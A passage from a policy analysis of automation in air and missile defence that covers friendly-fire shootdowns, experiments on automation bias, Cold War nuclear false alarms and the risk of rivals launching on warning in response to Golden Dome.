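| British Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft labelled a missile; its IFF probably failed | Crew accepted the wrong label | Yes | Battery cut off from the wider air picture |
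| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Officer did not realise the launchers would fire | Yes, crews trusted the track | Order had an effect the officer did not intend |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Directions wrong because the crew had misaligned the unit | Operator took an airliner for a cruise missile | Possibly, he accepted the displayed direction | Report never reached the command centre |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data link faults | Crew took friendly jets for missiles | Possibly, the crew did not know IFF had failed | Calls to cease fire unheard or ignored |
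| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | No detection, reason classified | Soldiers told it was safe | Not established | Requests for drone defences unmet, according to soldiers |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Friendly jets taken for enemies | Not established | Not established |

The table separates causes that contributed to one another in practice. On the Gettysburg, an equipment fault led to a human error partly because nobody had told the people on watch about the fault. In the Flight 752 shootdown, people caused the machine's error by setting it up wrongly.

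Telling crews to question the software more might have helped the Patriot crews, but it could have made things worse on the Vincennes, where the data were right and the crew misunderstood what was happening. Keeping a person in the decision would not have been enough, because in the five shootdowns with published findings, a person ordered the shot or gave the order that led to it.

Communication failed in every case with published findings, although the airliner's silence in 1988 was a different kind of failure from a broken data link. Better links are therefore one of the stronger arguments for the networks that militaries are now building, but these links can also carry wrong tracks. The battery that shot down the Tornado needed more information from other units, while the crew of the Vincennes may have been confused by a network that reused a track number.

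In all five of those shootdowns, the crew was also at war or expecting an attack, which changes how people interpret the same evidence. Suppose an ambiguous signal is 20 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If only one track in 1,000 is a missile, a track that gives this signal has about a 2% chance of being one, but if half the tracks are missiles, the chance is about 95%. A crew that has just come under attack may reason as if the chance were 95%, even when most of the aircraft nearby are friendly.

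A missed attack can make the next mistaken shot more likely. The Vincennes shot down an airliner a year after the attack on the Stark, and the F-15Es were shot down a day after the deaths at Port Shuaiba. The order of events does not prove that one caused the other, but it is a reason not to measure false alarms and missed detections as if they were independent. A test could put crews through a surprise attack and then send friendly aircraft towards them.

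### What older automation can tell us about machine learning

Many of these faults would also affect a learned model, because it would use the same inputs. A model connected to the misaligned Tor unit would also have received the wrong direction for Flight 752. On the Gettysburg, a model trained with working IFF might have treated the lack of a reply as strong evidence of a missile, as the crew may have done.

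The cases are less informative about errors specific to machine learning. After the Tornado shootdown, the British board could examine Patriot's rules and conclude that they were too broad. With a learned model, investigators would need the exact version, its training data and a recording of its inputs. They could then run it again with one input changed, such as a working IFF reply, to find what caused the wrong label. They can't rerun a crew's decision in this way, and the crew's memories of a few frightening minutes may be unreliable.

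The cases also don't show whether machine learning would have prevented the deaths. It might have distinguished the Tornado from a missile by using more features of its flight, but narrower classification rules might have done so too. There were often simpler and cheaper remedies, such as an arrow showing that an aircraft is climbing, a check that the radar is pointing north, or a warning light when IFF fails.

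The record also leaves out most of the evidence needed to estimate how often crews or software make errors. Militaries investigate disasters but have less reason to study the many occasions when a crew correctly held fire, or when a wrong label disappeared before anyone acted on it. The second jet in the Gettysburg case is in the public record largely because the first was lost. If militaries recorded every wrong label, including those that led to no shot, they could compare error rates before and after adding machine learning without waiting for another shootdown.

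## Why do operators over-trust or ignore the machine, and what helps?

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less. In experiments, students and trained pilots followed a computer's wrong advice even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Neither reminders to check nor a second crew member helped in one of these experiments, but teaching people about the errors that automation causes cut wrong actions by about a third. Most of this evidence comes from volunteers and pilots rather than air defence crews.

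### Over-trust and its opposite

Automation bias means relying too heavily on a machine's output, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that software has labelled a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking a drone on a camera feed.

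Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-trust, is the rejection of correct advice from software. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias against the machine, although the crew seems to have misread correct data rather than distrusted it. A remedy for over-trust can make algorithm aversion worse. An operator who rejected every recommendation would never act on a wrong one, but would get no benefit from the correct ones.

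### What happened when a good assistant failed

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the map and gauges were always accurate but that the aid was not. Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to report six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

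| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They still did better overall than those without it, because the aid helped on the many events it handled correctly.

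The aid would have done more harm than good if following a wrong instruction were more than about 2.3 times as harmful as any other mistake. In air defence, a crew that follows a wrong instruction could shoot down an airliner.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it reported 81% of events when it actually reported 94%. Underestimating a machine's reliability is therefore not enough to make people check it.

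Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the computer displayed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

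*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) applies these findings to military systems, where operators have little time and many options. Cummings also studied which parts of controlling the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missiles to automate. A test of a simple decision aid for that job showed a potential for automation bias. Operators can redirect these missiles in flight within minutes, so the task is closer to air defence than the students' work with gauges was.

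### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing.

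People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but the rate for the most knowledgeable is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

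Participants also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds hid one of the aircraft's features completely, so taking advice may have been sensible.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment, in May 2025, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

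The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. According to the paper, they rejected it in 44.4% of rounds, compared with 45.1% for the civilians. These figures are probably too high. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start and stayed right may count as having rejected the AI. AI advice came up in about four rounds out of nine, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The paper counts 516 rounds, so it probably did not exclude those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

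### Why people stop checking

Checking takes attention, and it rarely finds a mistake when the machine is accurate. If software is wrong once in 1,000 tracks and a check takes 10 seconds, an operator spends nearly three hours checking for each mistake found. During a long, quiet watch, the operator may never find one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make each remaining error harder to catch.

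Frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore the machine. If 19 out of 20 alarms are false, an operator who ignores them all is right 95% of the time but misses every attack. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable.

Workload and time pressure leave operators less attention for checking, and the students' aid didn't free up any. They tracked the moving target no better with it and found the work just as hard. Shaw, in *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper for an Indian defence think tank, argues that thin air and cold make the problem worse for India's mountain units, because tired soldiers will accept a clear recommendation instead of comparing it with a map. Shaw cites research on how altitude affects thinking, but no test of soldiers using AI.

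People also lose skills they stop using. Kahn and colleagues describe Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The many warnings made it very hard for the pilots to work out what was happening, and the accident raised concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying by hand. An air defence crew that lets software identify every track could have the same trouble when the software fails during a raid.

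Unclear responsibility is another cause. Students in the 1999 experiment who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling after the flights, so it isn't clear whether the feeling or the errors came first. Cummings argues that a computer can create a "moral buffer", a feeling of distance that lets operators disown the results of their actions. Her evidence includes Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. About 70% refused when they could see the person, compared with 35% when they could not. The comparison with software is loose, because Milgram's participants were obeying a human experimenter.

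Fear of blame can also give even a sceptical commander a reason to follow the AI. Shaw points out that a commander who overrides it and fails may be blamed for ignoring intelligence, while one who follows it can say in their defence that the system indicated a valid target.

### How well volunteers stand in for crews

The experiments are better evidence of why people make these errors than of how often air defence crews would make them. Some features of the 1999 experiment were realistic. For example, a gauge stayed in the red zone for only 10 seconds, about as long as a ship's crew may have to consider firing at a fast missile. But the aid failed on 12 of 100 events in little more than an hour, while a crew may go months without a serious failure and so be less ready for one.

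The students also had only course credit at stake. An air-defence crew has stronger reasons to be careful, but it is under stress and may expect an attack. The pilots' reaction to the false fire message suggests that professional training doesn't remove the problem.

The cadets are closer to air defence crews than the students, since they have military training and will become Army officers. But they were about 22 years old and answered a 12-minute online survey for a small course bonus, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians had done the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, so military training may not explain the whole difference. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, because nobody could change an answer in the rounds without advice.

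A study of serving crews would need to use their own consoles, include long quiet periods, and record both when they accept wrong advice and when they reject correct advice.

### Different habits in the Army and Navy

Training reinforced the Army's preference for automatic mode in Patriot and the Navy's preference for human decisions in Aegis. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army training relied on "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence.

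A 1991 Navy training manual warned Aegis crews that their IFF equipment might not be working. If an aircraft did not reply, the manual told them to get as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at it. But if time was short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Crews were therefore taught to doubt the equipment, but to treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy when under pressure. That rule is dangerous if the ship's own IFF has failed, as it had on the Gettysburg.

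Both services have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and there are too few cases to show which habit is safer. They also face different threats, and Patriot crews have more reason to expect ballistic missiles. But the Navy needs a large crew to have several sailors help identify a track. If AI lets the Navy put fewer sailors on watch, it could lose the people who now question the software.

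### Better displays and fault warnings

Showing operators the raw evidence is not always enough to stop them over-trusting the machine. The students in the 1999 experiment had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid's messages, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions. A display probably works better if it highlights the conflict, for example by showing "labelled missile, but climbing and slowing" beside the track. An operator can read that in a couple of seconds, while comparing several readings might take ten.

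Telling people how reliable the software is may help trained users more than others. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The advice was equally likely to be right under both descriptions, so the experiment shows that the cadets paid attention to the description, but not that it made them more accurate.

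An inaccurate confidence score, like those in the radar tests off Yantai, could do harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. They cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to check the output themselves.

General reminders seem to do little. In a second experiment by Skitka's group, adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no measurable effect on errors. Car makers have had similar trouble. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 to add stronger alerts and checks, and a few months later the US road safety regulator began investigating the recalled software.

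Warning the crew about sensor faults is a more promising use of alerts, because the crew can't work out these faults from the screen. The case for this comes from accidents rather than experiments. If IFF fails, the display should replace "no reply" with "IFF not working" on every affected track. The crew could read this in almost no time, and the system could test its IFF by regularly querying a friendly aircraft known to answer. But designers would have to keep such warnings few and specific, since a burst of them during an attack could confuse a crew as it confused the pilots of Flight 447.

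### Practice with a machine that is wrong

Skitka's second experiment gives the best evidence for training. It involved 144 students, working alone or in pairs, and compared three kinds of instruction.

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, with both errors explained | 2.59 |

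Explaining the errors to students led them to follow a third fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed 43% of them. None of the training reduced errors of omission. Unlike a wrong instruction, a missed event gives a person nothing to check.

Exercises that include deliberately wrong machine recommendations could train crews as well as test them. Shaw recommends such exercises and says that Indian military courses mostly teach what AI is rather than how it fails. The training takes hours, but because it happens beforehand, it doesn't slow crews during an attack. Trainers should mix the wrong advice with plenty of good advice and score crews' responses to both, or crews may learn to reject everything.

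A few trials are not enough to show that a crew is ready. If a crew catches all five wrong recommendations in an exercise, its true rate of accepting them could still plausibly be as high as 45%. It would have to catch about 60 in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%.

Crews also need new training when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators found that pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed. Retraining a machine-learning model could cause a similar problem, because the screen may look the same while the model makes different mistakes.

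### Second checks and crew rotation

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In Skitka's experiment, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, which may have distracted them, but a busy air defence crew has distractions too. People also often make less effort in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Cummings therefore suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, the opposite of what the Navy usually does.

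A second check catches more errors if it is independent. If two people each accept a wrong label 40% of the time and judge it independently, both will accept it only 16% of the time. If the second person follows the first, both will accept it 40% of the time. But requiring both to agree also blocks some correct shots. If each independently approves firing at 95% of real threats, both will approve only about 90% of the time.

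One person can keep a check independent by identifying the track before seeing the software's label. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, and they followed wrong advice much less often than the students with the automated aid, but the tasks were too different to show that the order was the reason. If a second person works at the same time as the first, the check adds little delay but needs another trained operator. If they work one after the other, the check might take 10 seconds, which a crew could have time for against a slow missile but not a fast one. The crew also needs a rule for what happens if the two still disagree when time runs out.

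There is less evidence for crew rotation, since none of these experiments varied how long people stayed on duty. Shorter watches should help with fatigue and boredom, but each handover takes time, and the new operator starts with a poorer understanding of the situation. Commanders should therefore avoid handovers during a raid. If operators changed every two hours and overlapped for five minutes, each console would need an extra hour of staff time a day.

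Rotating people between supervising the software and identifying tracks by hand could also keep their skills up. Aviation Today argues that pilots who regularly fly by hand are probably better at monitoring the computer, but offers no measurements.

### Recording overrides

The system could automatically record each recommendation and the crew's response without taking any of the crew's time during an engagement. Requiring a typed reason for every override would take seconds and make agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. An officer can ask for the reason afterwards.

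It is uncertain whether such records would make crews more careful. Cummings reports an experiment from 2000 in which people who had to justify how they worked in a flight simulation made fewer errors of both kinds. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried a similar approach with pilots of highly automated aircraft, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

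Militaries should record when crews agree with the machine as well as when they override it. If crews are questioned only about overrides, they will learn that agreeing is safer, and nobody will notice when they accept wrong advice that happens to do no harm. The system should also save what the screen showed at each decision, since some of the pilots later remembered signs of trouble that had never appeared.

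## Could a false warning start or widen a war?

After a false warning, a defender may fire interceptors at something that is not an attack, which can kill an aircrew or an airliner's passengers. A nuclear power may also fire its own missiles in reply to an attack that never happened, which could kill millions. No false warning is publicly known to have caused a nuclear launch. In the best-known cases, officers recognised the error within minutes, mostly because a second source of data showed no attack. AI could make false warnings rarer, but if one model interprets all the sensors, it could also remove this check.

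### How one mistake can lead to the other

The same US satellites are used to cue interceptors and warn the president, so a false track could reach a launcher and the White House at almost the same time. If interceptors then fired automatically, officials might take the launch as confirmation of an attack, even though the same false track had triggered it.

Another country could also misread the launch of interceptors. Those that guard the United States against ICBMs are large rockets with bright plumes. If several left Alaska during a crisis, Russian officers would have to judge whether they were interceptors or the start of an attack. In a conventional war, a government might bomb a neighbour's launchers because it believed it had intercepted a missile that never existed.

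But a working defence can also make retaliation less urgent. If satellite data showed two missiles, a US president could order interceptors to fire and wait to see whether anything landed. If the missiles weren't real, the US would have lost only a few interceptors. The president would not have this choice if the data showed 200 missiles, far more than the US stock of interceptors could stop.

The US Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) recommended keeping the judgement of whether an attack is under way separate from the response to it. Golden Dome's command network, which will link sensors to launchers, could blur that separation. Its designers could help preserve the separation by ensuring that an interceptor launch never counts as evidence in the assessment that goes to the president.

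### Who might launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles before a reported attack lands. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German research institute bidt, explains that this is meant to protect a country's ability to strike back. The policy appeals most to countries that keep missiles in silos, because an enemy knows where the silos are and could destroy them. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a country that relies on them can wait.

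Leaders would have little time to decide. From the 1970s, US satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet ICBM attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. It quotes one former official's estimate that the president would have three to seven of those minutes.

The United States has long kept the option of launching quickly. In the late 1950s the Air Force wanted missiles it could launch within minutes, and Minuteman was such a missile, according to the National Security Archive. Bruce Blair, a researcher and former launch officer, argued that safeguards weakened after planners adopted a "launch under attack" option in the late 1970s. US guidance published in 2013 kept the option but called for reducing its role.

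Russia's published doctrine, revised in 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as one condition under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The doctrine allows launch on warning but does not require it. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, says in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon says in its annual reports on China's military that China is developing the ability to launch on warning.

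### Four false alarms

Ambiguous warnings were routine even in the 1970s. Early-warning satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. In 1979 US officers held 1,544 routine conferences about such detections and about changes to the sensors, and another 78 about possible threats to North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. They called a more serious conference, which included senior commanders, four times between October 1979 and June 1980. They never reached the last stage, which would have brought in the president.

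On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. The simulated attack was realistic, so its pattern gave little reason for doubt. Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning, at least 10 fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars. Neither showed an attack, so they cancelled the alert within minutes, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

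A famous story about that day may actually describe an alarm the following June. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. But Forden puts that day's alarm shortly before 9 a.m., while the June alarm came in the middle of the night.

That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. A faulty 46-cent chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

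Officers doubted the warning because the numbers followed no plausible pattern and differed between command posts, and the sensors did not confirm them. Strategic Air Command could check the sensors itself because the satellites and some radars sent it data directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD had no display of the warnings it was sending out. The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was rerunning the system to find the fault. NORAD then changed the test message and added a display of outgoing warnings.

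Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. But political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time, according to the National Security Archive. His concern was realistic, because on 15 March 1980 Soviet forces had fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers checking the sensors would have found real launches.

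On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had about ten minutes to judge the alarm, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, according to Physics Today. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would have taken several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon.

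Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, but Russia Matters reports that the system sent it to the General Staff automatically. Petrov's main argument could also have failed if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, because that many missiles would have made the alarm more convincing. The Soviet Union later put warning satellites in a different orbit, apparently to view the US missile fields from a second angle.

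On 25 January 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights climbed to about 1,500 km. To Russian radar operators, it resembled a US submarine missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the operators. Because the rocket was real, a second radar would also have detected it. Officers realised it was harmless when they saw it flying away from Russia. Forden thinks Russia's satellites also reassured its leaders by showing no launches from US missile fields.

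President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Podvig's account is more convincing because he spoke to people who knew the system and because a single missile is a poor reason for full retaliation. But his sources may have wanted to play down a failure.

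### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is

dp/(dp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the daily chance of an attack, d is the share of attacks detected, and f is the daily chance of a false alarm. Counting over 100 million days makes the result easier to follow. There would be 100 attacks in that time.

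| Warning system | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| One sensor with ten times fewer false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 1 | About 99% |

Even a tenfold cut in false alarms, which would be a large technical achievement, would leave about ten alarms in eleven false. Requiring two sensors to agree helps much more, because both must make a mistake on the same day for a false alarm to occur. But the defender would miss one more attack in 100 and would have to wait for the second sensor. During the Cold War, the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of ICBMs, so waiting for them used up 10 to 15 minutes of the satellites' warning time.

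The result also depends on the assumed chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. In a crisis, leaders might put it at one in 1,000 per day. An alarm from the single sensor would then seem about 91% likely to be real. If the true chance were only one in 100,000, the correct figure would be 9%. A crisis may also cause more false alarms, since both sides move forces and hold exercises.

### When two sensors share one model

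Sunlight on a cloud can trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite without affecting a radar, so each can check the other. Hart and Goldwater describe this cross-check as a fundamental part of the US system. But it works only if data from the two sensors also stay separate during processing. In 1980 both kinds of sensor worked, but the equipment that passed on the combined result caused the error.

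Using a single AI model to interpret both satellite and radar data could create a similar weakness. Suppose a satellite reports a reflection as a launch, and a radar then receives a faint echo that the software would normally reject as clutter. The model may label the echo a missile because it has learned that echoes soon after a launch report usually are. The screen then shows two confirmations, although the second depends on the first. A gap in the training data, a faulty software update or a hacker could also affect both readings at once.

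Even a small fault shared by both sensors would make a confirmed alarm much less reliable. If 1% of each sensor's false alarms came from a model error that affected both, there would be 100 joint false alarms in 100 million days instead of one. An alarm confirmed by both sensors would then be real only about half the time. If the shared portion were 10%, only 9% of confirmed alarms would be real, the same as for the improved single sensor.

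Designers could use a separate model for each sensor, train each model on different data, and combine the results only at the end. Officers should also be able to look at each sensor's data directly, as they did in 1979 and 1980. Testers could feed the system data showing a false launch from one sensor and no launch from the other, to check that it does not report that the sensors agree.

GAO told Congress in 1985 that computers at NORAD and the other command posts did not process data identically. It treated this as a problem, and different results could confuse officers. But programs that work differently are also less likely to make the same mistake.

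### Would AI make warnings safer?

Supporters expect AI to reduce errors and give leaders more time to decide, an argument that Amoroso and colleagues describe and then criticise. Past alarms give it some support. In 1983, a model that accounted for the sun's position might have rejected the reflections. In 1995, software that compared radar tracks with launch notices might have identified the Norwegian rocket. AI might also reduce the number of routine conferences, which averaged almost seven a day in the 18 months to June 1980. But better analysis would not have prevented the 1980 alarm, because the chip corrupted the message after the analysis.

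It is difficult to prove that a new system is safer. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. Replaying old recordings would be faster, but they cover only conditions that have already occurred, and none includes a large nuclear attack. The alignment of sun, satellite and missile fields behind the 1983 Soviet false alarm may have been the first since the system entered service the year before, so earlier recordings might not have included it.

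Learned models can also make mistakes that people would easily avoid. Amoroso and colleagues cite research in which specially designed inputs fool an AI system but not a human, and they can't rule out similar errors in nuclear warning. They add that legal scholars have hardly examined whether a country that retaliates because of an honest mistake could claim self-defence.

A false warning is more dangerous if officers cannot see how the model produced it. bidt argues that officers would have no time to check AI warnings and "can only believe what the machine delivers". That would be true if they had only the model's output, but it is too pessimistic if they can still consult the sensors, as officers did within minutes in 1979.

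Reducing false alarms could also make the remaining ones more dangerous. Officers who assessed 78 possible threats in 1979 regularly practised dismissing false ones. If AI removed nearly all of these, officers would get less practice, and the few alarms left would probably be the most convincing. People also tend to check reliable machines less. But constant false alarms could hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have handled a real attack if it had followed a burst of erroneous data.

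Faster warnings may also prompt hasty precautions. RSIS points out that leaders need less confidence to raise their forces' readiness than to decide what a warning means. The other side may interpret the higher readiness as preparation for an attack.

During the Cold War, people worried that a false warning could start a war. After the 1979 false alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might respond to a US alert and set off a chain reaction. One official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

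Automated responses on both sides could speed up such a chain reaction. Suppose a false alarm leads one country's software to estimate a 1% chance of attack and raise the alert level. The rival's software detects this and raises its own alert. The first system treats the rival's alert as ten times more likely if an attack is coming than if one isn't, so its estimate rises to 9%. Neither side has planned an attack, but the software counts reactions to its own alert as new evidence, so another round raises the estimate to 50%.

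People can interrupt this process if they have to confirm a warning before taking precautions. In June 1980 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued procedures for confirming computer-generated warnings before raising readiness or moving forces, according to an official history published by the National Security Archive. RSIS suggests that leaders also consider whether a response would be visible to others and reversible. But waiting is risky because bombers on the ground may have only minutes to escape a real attack.

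Automation can also reduce the pressure to launch early. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. A government that trusted such a system would have less reason to launch on warning. But if the system itself went wrong, very few people would be in a position to stop it.

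### Could Golden Dome push rivals to launch sooner?

A limited missile defence is more useful against a weakened enemy than against one at full strength. Suppose a country has 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. If its enemy's shield can stop 20 missiles, none of the 10 survivors would get through.

| The country's choice | Missiles it could fire | Missiles that get past the shield |
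|---|---|---|
| Wait for the attack to land | 10 | 0 |
| Triple its force to 300 and wait | 30 | 10 |
| Hide 60 of its 100 missiles and wait | 64 | 44 |
| Launch all 100 on warning | 100 | 80 |

Launching on warning gets the most missiles past the other side's missile defences and needs no new missiles, but it leaves the country most exposed to a false alarm. Hiding missiles on submarines or mobile launchers is safer because the country can wait before launching. Podvig (2006) argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that cutting the missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads a side would not reduce the risk of accidental launch, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

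In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first and called its plans for Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" (Liang, 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). They were also concerned that the programme would help the United States stop missiles before launch, according to Air University (2025), a US Air Force institution. That fear could encourage them to launch quickly even if the shield worked poorly.

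In May 2026 Russia and China called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reports that they also criticised Washington for not working on a replacement for a major nuclear arms treaty. China's foreign ministry separately warned of an arms race, according to CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*.

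The US government presents the shield as defensive. Trump's January 2025 order describes its purpose as protecting Americans from attack and securing the country's ability to retaliate. Officials have also given the first stage a much smaller task than stopping Russia's full arsenal. Air University objects that the 2025 statement leaves out China's and Russia's own space-based programmes, and CSIS notes that China has tested a system for attacking from orbit. These points address the charge of hypocrisy better than the fear of a first strike, because a rival would have to plan for what the shield could do, whatever its stated purpose.

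The statements are good evidence of what Russia and China object to, but they don't show that either country has changed its forces in response. Both have reasons to blame Washington for their own weapons programmes. In 2018 Russia announced weapons designed to evade US defences, and in 2021 researchers found large new missile silo fields in China, both well before Trump's order. Golden Dome is therefore more likely to reinforce existing build-ups than to have started them. There is less public evidence of a move towards quicker launch, which would also be harder for outsiders to detect.

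The risk depends partly on how large Golden Dome becomes. A first stage based on existing interceptors would hardly affect Russia, which has well over 1,000 long-range nuclear warheads. But missiles take years to build, so Russian and Chinese planners have to consider what the United States might have by 2035, including interceptors in orbit. A published limit on the number of interceptors might reassure them, although it would conflict with Trump's goal of protecting the country against any missile attack.

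Sharing warning data might help less than it seems. In the 1990s the Clinton administration proposed a joint US-Russian centre to share such data. Forden argues that Russia would never trust the United States to report an American attack, so outside help would have to give Russia more confidence in its own sensors.

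## What do current rules require?

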